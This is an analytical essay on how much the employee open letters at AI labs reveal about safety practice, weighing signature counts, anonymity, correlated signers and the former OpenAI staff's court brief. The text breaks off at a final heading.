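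The shares would be higher among research staff, whose opinion on automated research presumably counts for more. LinkedIn's totals do not separate researchers from salespeople, but the calculation is simple:

share of research staff who signed = share of all staff who signed × (research staff as a fraction of signers ÷ research staff as a fraction of all staff)

The signers included recruiters, account executives and an OpenAI lawyer as well as researchers, and hundreds gave no job title. The table uses akrolsmir's counts and Trask's headcounts. Its last two columns are based on guesses that 90% of signers were research or engineering staff and that such staff make up either a third or a sixth of each company.

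| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of research staff, if a third of the company | Share of research staff, if a sixth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | 9% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5% | 10% |
| All three | 1,054 | 26,259 | 4.0% | 11% | 22% |

The signers were a small minority of all staff, and a majority of research staff only if Anthropic employs very few researchers. The Google row is the least reliable because its headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, while some of the 191 signers work elsewhere in Google, including a security chief at Google Cloud. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the share for Google as a whole is far lower.

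Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on them. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan there was "such strong consensus" across rival companies. That fairly describes several of their chief scientists, but 4% is too small a share to show a consensus among the staff as a whole.

Anthropic's staff signed at five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, a difference that fits several explanations. Anthropic's employees may have more to worry about, or Anthropic may hire people who care about risk and let them speak. The chief executive's signature would also have encouraged others at Anthropic to sign.

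### What a missing signature means

Signing the letter differed from voting because not every employee was given the chance to sign, nobody could sign against it, and signing was not secret. Outsiders don't know how many employees the organisers approached or how many saw the text before launch.

A count of signers sets only a minimum for the number who agree. The 533 signatures from Anthropic employees are equally consistent with limited agreement and nearly unanimous agreement. If every employee who agreed with the statement signed it, about 10% of the staff agreed. If only one in ten of those who agreed signed, 5,330 people agreed, which is nearly the whole company.

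Later signatures are some evidence that many non-signers had no objection. The total rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,224 a day later. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put it at 1,293 by Thursday morning, and Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August. It would have been wrong to count the 190 people who joined within five days as opponents because they had not signed on launch day. Later signers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

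Altman is not among the executives at the head of the list, but he told reporters that pacing AI as it becomes more capable "is in everyone's interest", and his company endorsed the statement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also missing from the head of the list. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, wrote in her comment that he had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

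Others may have agreed but been too cautious to sign. On launch day, 267 people signed anonymously, so worry about being identified was fairly common even among signers. Some non-signers surely disagreed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk of doom on the day his chief scientist signed. An outsider with only the list cannot tell these groups apart.

Signers could also see who had signed before them, and some signed so that others would see their support. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped that people at every company would see that the others also wanted to slow down. This is a sensible reason to sign, but it means that later signatures were partly a response to earlier ones.

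### How many independent witnesses there were

When people influence one another, or all rely on the same information, each additional person who agrees tells an outsider less. The effective number of signers is the number of independent witnesses that would carry as much information as the whole group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of signers and r is the correlation between their views. An r of 0 means that they judge independently, and an r of 1 means that they all make the same judgement, so the group provides only as much evidence as one witness.

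The formula for the effective number comes from the accuracy of an average. Suppose each signer estimates how well their industry tests its models, and each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, so the average becomes more accurate as more people sign. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the value of m for which m independent signers would give the same variance, σ²/m.

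Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 0.05, a correlation too weak for anyone to notice between two colleagues. For the 13 signers of Right to Warn, the denominator is 1 + 12 × 0.05, or 1.6, so the effective number is 13 divided by 1.6, or about 8. For the 1,134 launch-day signers of Pacing the Frontier, the denominator is 1 + 1,133 × 0.05, or 57.65, and the effective number is about 20. The 190 people who signed in the next five days added only about a twentieth of a witness, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows and here cannot exceed 20.

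| Correlation r | 13 signers | 1,134 signers | Ceiling (1/r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 1,134 | None |
| 0.01 | 11.6 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

Treating correlated signatures as independent can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a reader considers one signature very weak evidence of poor safety practice, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. If all 1,134 signatures were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.01 to the power of 1,134, or nearly 80,000, which would raise a 25% suspicion to near certainty. If they are equivalent to only 20 independent signatures, the combined ratio is about 1.2, and the suspicion rises to 29%.

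The real correlation among these signers was probably well above 0.05. They all signed the same prepared text, many of them worked together, and they had just read the same news. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for his concern. Of the 1,134 signers, 804 worked outside OpenAI, and most of them presumably learned of the break-in from OpenAI's public disclosure.

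The formula is only a rough guide. Nobody can measure r from a list on which everyone agrees, and r varies between pairs, because two people on one team at Anthropic have more in common than either has with an engineer at Meta. Strictly, r should describe the correlation between the signers' errors, so if a hundred people agree because each of them separately saw the same failed test, their agreement is not a reason to discount them. The formula also gives every signer equal weight, though a signer who ran a test knows more about it than those who didn't. It doesn't correct for selection either, since the 20 effective witnesses all come from the people who chose to sign.

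Any influence the signers had on each other matters only when a reader uses their opinion as evidence of something else. It doesn't change the number of employees who were willing to endorse the statement, which was 1,134 on launch day.

### The letter that nearly everyone signed

The number of signatures on a letter does not by itself show how a company treats safety, even when nearly all the staff sign, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that by Monday evening more than 700 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The Irish Times put the final figure for that day at 747, or 97%.

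The signers threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman from the board had "jeopardized all this work", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signers included Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said that he "deeply regrets" his part in it.

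Employees had a good deal of money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. A person with knowledge of the matter, cited in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, said only that his absence could jeopardise it. OpenAI and Thrive declined to comment. Each new signature also put the money of those who had not yet signed at greater risk, because shares in a company that had lost most of its staff would be worth very little.

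Some signers later described their motives to Business Insider. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays that reporting and says staff did not much want to join Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech adds that some felt pressured to sign, and that one employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive but had equity to consider. These accounts are second-hand and seem to come from the same few interviews, so they don't show how common such feelings were.

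Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later gave a harsher account on a podcast. Gizmodo's *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter* quotes her as saying that people had seen Altman retaliate against critics and "were really afraid of what might happen to them". Toner lost her board seat in the dispute, so she was hardly neutral. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that another of her claims, about Altman's time at Y Combinator, was untrue. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, also responded on the podcast.

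Even a little pressure to sign can make near-unanimity weak evidence of what employees think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of employees who wanted Altman back would sign, and that 90% of those who didn't would also sign, because of the money or their colleagues. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 as evidence that its signer wanted him back. A refusal is ten times as likely from someone who didn't want him back as from someone who did. At OpenAI in 2023, the 23 people who held out may have revealed more about their opinions than the 747 who signed. Signing Pacing the Frontier revealed more than not signing it, because most people did not sign and those who did had made more of a choice.

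The 2023 letter is almost worthless as evidence about safety practice. Staff would have wanted to save the share sale and disliked how the board had acted whether or not the company was careful about safety. Sutskever signed even though the superalignment team he helped lead reportedly received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. The signers did not write that they had confidence in OpenAI's safety work, and the 97% support for Altman does not show that they did.

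### Broad wording and large counts

A large count is better evidence of opinion. The 1,134 signatures show that worry about automated AI research extended beyond a few dissidents and beyond one company, and that people in charge of the research shared it. Some critics suspected the signers of trying to hold back competitors or advertise their products. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He can speak only for his acquaintances, but an insincere campaign of this size would need many people to keep quiet.

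Staff opinion is worth knowing when the question is political. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published his estimates of how the world would handle advanced AI, became more optimistic about a deliberate slowdown, largely because of the statement. This is a reasonable use of the number of signatures, because a government that wants to build tools for a slowdown needs the companies' cooperation, and their senior researchers now seem less likely to refuse.

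The organisers got so many signatures partly by asking people to agree to very little. Zvi, who admired the drafting, listed the choices that widened its appeal. The signers asked for preparation rather than immediate action, used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wanted a blunter text, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

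The 70 comments that signers had posted by the end of launch day show how widely people who accepted this wording disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and the need to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam, who had called a demand in the Right to Warn letter "obviously crazy", signed this one but admitted that he did not know what form the tools should take. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined it as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given place.

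Each of these people counts as one signature. An outsider who sees only the total learns that they all accept the mildest claim in the text, but can't tell how many would accept a stronger one. The total also doesn't show what they think of their employers. Pachocki signed, and so did Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni that autumn, and they then wrote that the company could not make AI safe on its own.

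Only a handful of the comments touch on internal practice, but those come closer to describing it than the statement does. Hadfield wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, thought that safety gets only brief attention across the industry before the race resumes. Jon Wolverton of Google described a feeling that competition leads all the companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. None of the three gave an example of a corner cut or a project dropped. Still, these few comments are a better starting point for learning about safety practice than the number of signatures.

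Pachocki went much further in a blog post that September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he oversees its research, and his judgement covered the state of safety work at his own company. It is still an inference, and he named no test or incident. But he would have been very unlikely to write it if OpenAI's monitoring had been fully adequate, whereas he could have signed Pacing the Frontier in either case.

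## What anonymous signatures add and take away

Pachocki published his judgement under his own name, but six of the 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* were anonymous. Readers know only where each of the six had worked and whether they still worked there.

| Signers of Right to Warn | Named | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
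| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

Nobody still working at OpenAI gave a name. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who did.

Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the five who gave their names were all among the seven who had left. Only 21 of the 462 ways to pick five people from the eleven would pick only former employees. If leaving the company made no difference, this split would therefore occur about 4.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Current staff probably had a reason to stay anonymous that most former staff did not, and the signers offered one when they wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

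It is harder to tell how afraid the four anonymous OpenAI employees were, because people who raise concerns at ordinary companies often hide their names too. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for other organisations, found in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* that 55% of reports at the median organisation were anonymous in 2025. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, put the figure at 56% of its cases. Suppose, as a guess, that staff with no special fear would sign a critical letter anonymously 55% of the time, and that staff who expect punishment would do so 90% of the time. If the four decided independently, the probability that all would stay anonymous is 66% if they expected punishment and 9% if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 7. But they may well have decided together, since a single named OpenAI employee would have drawn all the attention.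 If so, their choices count as one decision and the ratio is 90 divided by 55, or 1.6, which is probably closer to the truth.

Two of the six anonymous signers had already left OpenAI, so it could no longer fire them. They may have withheld their names because they worried about their shares, a new employer or calls from journalists. Even if all six were afraid, their fear doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished them. It is evidence only about whether staff felt free to object, not about how OpenAI tested its models.

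The list is also a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind, because Nanda was the only current DeepMind employee who signed, and he may have been unusually secure or bold. He still worked at Google in July 2026, when he signed Pacing the Frontier, but nobody can look up what happened to the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously.

### We Will Not Be Divided

We Will Not Be Divided, a letter that Google and OpenAI staff published in February 2026, had far more anonymous signatures. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop certain limits on classified use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Engadget reported that the Pentagon was also talking to Google and OpenAI about using their models for classified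 work.

The signers accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They urged the leaders of both companies to refuse together.

When Engadget counted just over 450 signers of the letter, about half had given their names. The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder reported nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition in support of the letter, gave a total of more than 330 on 27 February. A day later, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar described it as almost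 a thousand.

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune reported that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote separately to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Google's staff had some reason to think protest could work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire.

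An anonymous signature served the purpose the signers described nearly as well as a named one. An OpenAI engineer who wondered whether Google's staff would also object needed only an accurate count of the objectors. Google's management might have cared more about the names, because someone who won't object publicly to a contract may also be less likely to refuse to work on it. So 300 anonymous signers could be a smaller threat to management than 300 named ones.

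The letter contains little about internal safety practice, whoever signed it, because its main factual claim is about the government's tactics. About half of the early signers were anonymous, slightly below the usual share of anonymous reports to hotlines. That share alone is not a sign of unusual fear at Google or OpenAI, though the comparison is imperfect because a public letter and a private hotline attract different people.

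### Checking a signer whose name stays hidden

A signature count that includes anonymous people is only as reliable as the check on their identities. For We Will Not Be Divided, the organisers confirmed where anonymous signers worked but kept their names from the public. Engadget reported that all the signers were verified as current employees. The organisers promised to delete anonymous signers' identities within 24 hours. They did not work for Google or OpenAI, and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

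Much less is known about the checks on the other two letters. Right to Warn lists an employer for each anonymous signer but not who confirmed it. The group was small enough that its members may have known one another, and seven people put their reputations behind a list that included six anonymous signers. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) described all 1,134 launch-day signers of Pacing the Frontier as identity-checked but gave no method.

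The Future of Life Institute, which has published several open letters on AI, checks signatures with email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a human reviewer. For some signers, it also links to a public statement in which they say they signed. That check is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the institute, but it can't work for someone who wants to stay anonymous.

An outsider might get past these checks by borrowing a work account or fooling a reviewer. If the impostor uses a real employee's name, that person may notice and complain, but nobody can complain that a false "Anonymous" used their name. A handful of impostors would barely change a total of 900, but only four current OpenAI employees signed Right to Warn, all anonymously, so a single impostor would be a quarter of them.

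The same person might also sign twice, perhaps anonymously on the first day and by name a week later, after seeing colleagues do so. An organiser who has deleted the first record can't catch this unless they kept something else, such as a scrambled code computed from each work email address. But work addresses are easy to guess, so anyone who obtained the codes and knew how they were computed could run the staff directory through the same process and look for matches. To prevent this, the organiser would need to mix in a secret key and keep it safe, which brings back part of the risk that deletion was meant to remove.

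Readers also have to trust the organiser, who usually wants the count to be high. They can partly test that trust by checking the named signatures. If 5% of the names were false, someone who checked 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would suggest that the organiser had been careful with the named signatures, and probably with the anonymous ones too. But a dishonest organiser would put false entries among the anonymous signatures, because readers can't check those.

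Deleting the records of who signed makes some of these problems permanent. If Google had claimed in April 2026 that a tenth of the anonymous signers had never worked there, neither the organisers nor Google could have shown whether the claim was true.

There is still a good case for deletion, because a list of dissenters endangers the people on it. IPTF, a privacy project connected to the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of Venezuela, where 2.4 million people signed a petition in 2004 to force a recall vote on President Hugo Chávez. Luis Tascón, a member of the National Assembly, published the signers' details. IPTF concludes that the best petition system never creates a list and leaves only a count. A hack, a court order or a careless organiser could expose AI employees in the same way, on a smaller scale.

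Cryptography might reduce the trade-off between auditing and safety. *SecurePost* (Nekrasov, Iland and colleagues) describes a tool that lets members of a group post anonymously on social media while readers verify that each post came from the group. The group can also revoke a member's key. A similar system for company staff would let outsiders check signatures without a stored list of names. Someone would still have to decide who gets a key, and could make the same mistakes as the organiser of a letter.

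### What a reader learns from a name

Even a perfect check on employment shows only that an anonymous signer works at the company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and most of them have no more direct knowledge of safety testing than a well-read outsider.

Two comments on Pacing the Frontier, preserved in akrolsmir's copy, show how much the signer's role matters. Nicholas Joseph's remark about AI models doing his team's work is good evidence because he leads that team. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies debate whether AI will be advancing itself beyond their control in two years or in four. Readers can't tell whether this employee attends the meetings where research leaders plan the next year or heard about the debate in casual conversation, and the comment would be much stronger evidence in the first case.

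Anonymity can also hide when a signatory worked at the lab. The two anonymous former OpenAI employees who signed Right to Warn might have left a month before the letter or several years before it, and someone who had left by 2020 could not have witnessed how the company tested GPT-4.

Names also let readers check for conflicts of interest and follow people over time. At least three of the seven named signers of Right to Warn also signed Pacing the Frontier. By then Nanda was still at Google, but William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had joined Anthropic, a main competitor of OpenAI. Readers would want to know this when weighing a new criticism of OpenAI from Saunders, though it doesn't discredit what he told the Senate about the company two years earlier. Named critics can also build a track record, as Daniel Kokotajlo did with the India test, but readers can't credit an anonymous signer for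 having been right before.

The October 2026 letter by the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed shows how much a name and a short biography can add. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Tomek Korbak had investigated the cause of a drop in the "chain-of-thought monitorability" of the company's Astra-class models, meaning how well people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. They also wrote that Jasmine Wang had co-led its programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These details help readers judge what each researcher was in a position to know. Korbak's biography also gives a first-hand report that monitorability had dropped, which he could hardly have included without showing that he was close to the work.

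A few of the 867 signers counted as named on Pacing the Frontier gave only a single name, such as Jun or Shu, and a stranger learns little more from that than from "Anonymous". Others are easy to follow up, such as O'Callahan, who explained his reasons on his own website.

But anonymity also brings in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If Right to Warn had required names and the six anonymous signers had dropped out, its only current employee would have been Nanda, who had nothing he wanted to warn about. Everyone else would have been describing a company they had already left. Anonymity added at most six signers, though, because some of them might have given their names if that had been the only way to sign.

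Anonymity may add more when staff have new reasons to be cautious. In *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Dent (2026) reported that the three researchers warned their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on employees. Anyone at OpenAI who shares their concerns now has more reason to sign the next letter anonymously or not at all.

Anonymous signers of Pacing the Frontier were less likely to comment than named ones. By the end of launch day, 65 of the 867 named signers (7.5%) had left a public comment, compared with 5 of the 267 anonymous signers (1.9%). None of the five described a test, a broken rule or a decision at their own company. Perhaps they feared that details would identify them. Even with verified anonymity, describing something only a few people know can identify a signer, so it is much riskier than just signing.

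### Anonymity rates at different companies

It is tempting to use the share of anonymous signers to rank companies by how safe their staff feel. NAVEX suggests that a lower anonymous share of hotline reports may indicate more trust in an organisation's protections against retaliation, and Gregory Keating, of the employment law firm Littler, expects anonymous reporting to keep increasing amid job insecurity and fear of retaliation. The launch-day list for Pacing the Frontier allows a comparison:

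| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Of the OpenAI signers of Pacing the Frontier, 18% were anonymous, whereas all four current OpenAI employees who signed Right to Warn two years earlier did so anonymously. The company may have become more tolerant of criticism in that time, but a simpler explanation is that Right to Warn criticised AI companies, while OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier.

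Endorsement doesn't explain the rest of the table, though. Anthropic also endorsed the statement, yet its staff signed anonymously more often than Meta's. Meta's employees had more obvious reason to be cautious, since Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs on launch day, as The Next Web noted.

Frightened people can also decline to sign, which may be what happened at Meta. Suppose that 100 people at each of two companies agree with a letter. At the first, 50 are afraid, and 40 of them don't sign while 10 sign anonymously. The other 50 sign by name, so 10 of the 60 signatures, or 17%, are anonymous. At the second, only 30 are afraid, and all of them sign anonymously. The other 70 sign by name, so 30% of the signatures are anonymous. The company with more frightened staff has the lower anonymous share. Only 62 people at Meta signed, so its 18% anonymous share doesn't show that staff there were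 unafraid.

### Anonymous reports to company hotlines

Hotlines offer better data on whether anonymous claims are true, because companies investigate the claims and record the result. *Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2026) gives NAVEX's figures for 2025, which cover 2.37 million reports at 4,052 organisations with at least ten reports each. For each organisation, NAVEX calculates the share of completed investigations that confirmed the report at least in part. The median across organisations was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, and the gap has hardly changed since 2023.

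The odds that investigators confirmed a report were about half as high for anonymous reports (34 to 66) as for named ones (50 to 50). The true gap in outcomes is probably wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for "insufficient information", and investigators presumably lack information more often when they don't know whom to ask. If they closed 10 of every 100 named reports and 25 of every 100 anonymous ones for this reason, they would confirm 45 of the 100 named reports but only about 26 of the anonymous ones.

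An unconfirmed report may still be true. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up, so investigators often could not question them. The investigators also work for the organisation or on its behalf, and may be reluctant to confirm some kinds of complaint. They upheld only 16% of reports of retaliation.

Part of the gap arises because people report some kinds of complaint anonymously more often than others. Only 8% of data privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of all data privacy reports. Among human rights reports, 54% were anonymous and investigators confirmed 38%. At the median organisation, 71% of online reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports, yet investigators confirmed online reports more often (39% against 33%). If anonymity itself made reports much less reliable, investigators should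 have confirmed a smaller share of the online reports.

NAVEX's "Product quality and safety" category is probably the closest to the testing of AI models. Employees gave their names in 82% of those reports, and investigators confirmed 69% of them. Staff who report a faulty product can often point to the product as evidence. Someone who claimed that an AI company had skipped a particular test could also point to something specific, with or without giving a name.

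The hotline figures suggest an upper limit on how much to discount a claim for being anonymous. If named and anonymous reports are equally likely to be true before anyone investigates, halving the odds means halving the likelihood ratio. A reader who starts at 25% and gives a named employee's claim a ratio of 3 ends at 50%. The same claim from a verified but anonymous employee would have a ratio of about 1.5, a large discount that still raises the reader's estimate to 33%.

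Anonymity weakens a claim as evidence only when the claim depends on anonymous people alone. Anonymous signers of a shared letter make no separate allegation, and the named signers of Right to Warn vouched for the same text. Anonymity matters most for what the letter implies about conditions inside OpenAI in June 2024, because the only signers who still worked there were anonymous.

### How many people signed two documents

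Anonymity also makes it hard to count signers across documents. Right to Warn has 13 signatures, and the brief that former OpenAI employees filed in court in April 2025 has 12, all named. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed both, so the two documents have at most 21 different signers, and fewer if any of Right to Warn's anonymous signers also signed the brief.

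There may have been fewer, because any of the six anonymous signers of Right to Warn could also be among the eight other people on the brief. All six had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there in June 2024 could have left by the following April. If k of the six signed both, then

number of people = 13 + 12 − 4 − k = 21 − k

where k can be anything from 0 to 6. The arithmetic alone therefore allows as few as 15 people. Someone could try to narrow the range by comparing the dates on which the eight left OpenAI, but that would be a step towards exposing people who asked not to be named. It also shows how thin the protection is when the pool of possible signers is small.

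Not knowing whether 15 or 21 people signed matters less than the gap of six suggests. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for illustration, 21 people provide as much information as 10.5 independent witnesses, and 15 people as much as 8.8, a difference of less than two witnesses. Treating the two documents as the work of 25 separate witnesses would be a bigger mistake, especially since the four people known to have signed both include Kokotajlo and Saunders, whose accounts of OpenAI are already among the most detailed available.

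## What the former OpenAI employees' court filing adds

Twelve former OpenAI employees signed the April 2025 brief. Four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) had already signed Right to Warn. The other eight were Steven Adler, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment research or policy. Their time at OpenAI spanned 2018 to 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*.

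Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI and the other defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 11 April 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the former employees' brief in support of Musk's opposition to dismissal. Markov wrote on X that the filing was about the public interest and had nothing to do with Musk.

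### What the signers had seen for themselves

The brief's first-hand facts are mostly about what OpenAI's leaders told their staff. The signers wrote that executives had repeatedly stressed how much the mission depended on nonprofit control, and that this had helped OpenAI recruit, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). Firstpost reported that they also described an all-staff meeting around the end of 2020 at which Sam Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. Some people had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted that oversight, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

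These claims are easy to believe because a meeting of the whole staff has many witnesses and Altman said much the same in public. *Not for Private Gain* quotes his May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission.

At most ten of the twelve signers could have heard Altman say this at the meeting, and probably no more than nine. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and Campbell in 2021, so neither was there. Saunders left in February 2024 after three years on the staff, so he probably wasn't there either.

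The signers also made the legal argument that removing the nonprofit's control would violate OpenAI's mission and "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". Signers who joined OpenAI because of a promise can say what it meant to them, but having worked there doesn't make them authorities on charity law.

The signers' forecast is the part of the filing closest to internal safety practice. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The signers thought that shareholders in control of the company would instead want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They were predicting the incentives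 at a company that did not yet exist in that form. Someone who had joined OpenAI because of its nonprofit control would have objected to losing it however well the company tested its models, so the objection is almost no evidence that testing was poor.

### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration to the filing about the exit agreements OpenAI had used to stop departing staff from criticising it. According to Futurism, Altman told a staff meeting that he hadn't known about the clause that put people's equity at risk, and Vox then published documents showing that he had signed off on it. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", as Goldman reported. He thought Altman was therefore probably lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment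 to its Charter, which Markov called a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

Each of these conclusions is further than the last from what Markov witnessed. Staff at the meeting could hear Altman's denial, and anyone could read the documents. The conclusion that Altman lied is a reasonable inference, but it is not certain, because a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause. The claim about other lies depends on that inference, and the claim about the Charter depends on both. If a reader thinks each of the three steps is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 34%.

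Markov made his statement under penalty of perjury, the crime of knowingly stating something false under oath. This gives him a strong reason to be accurate about what Altman said in the meeting. It is a much weaker check on his opinion that Altman has "low integrity", because a prosecutor would have to show that Markov didn't believe it.

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations that Altman had been untruthful with his staff. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. Its for-profit arm, it said, would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", had the same structure. Markov was working at Anthropic at the time.

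### Why the judge refused the brief

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her order on the motions to dismiss, she wrote that it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding" of the legal issues she had to resolve.

To rule on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a valid legal claim. People who offer to confirm those facts can't help with that decision. Gonzalez Rogers would have had the same reason to refuse the brief whether or not it was accurate, so her refusal is almost no evidence either way about whether the signers were right.

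The judge had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, the nonprofit that later helped organise Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI and Microsoft had not consented to it, and Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) relied on the "broad discretion" of district courts to hear from outsiders. But Encode was supporting Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring while the case continued, and courts consider evidence and the public interest when they decide on an injunction. Encode also had no inside knowledge of OpenAI and wrote about what the restructuring would mean for the public. The footnote is too short to show how much the differences in timing and content each mattered.

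The former employees' first-hand knowledge of OpenAI was the best reason for an outsider to read their brief, but at that stage of the case it was also a reason for the judge to set the brief aside. If she had accepted it, the brief would have become part of the court record and she could have considered its arguments, but nobody would have tested its facts. Testing them requires witnesses whom the other side can question, and a year later Musk's lawyers called one of the twelve former employees as a witness.

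### From open letter to witness stand

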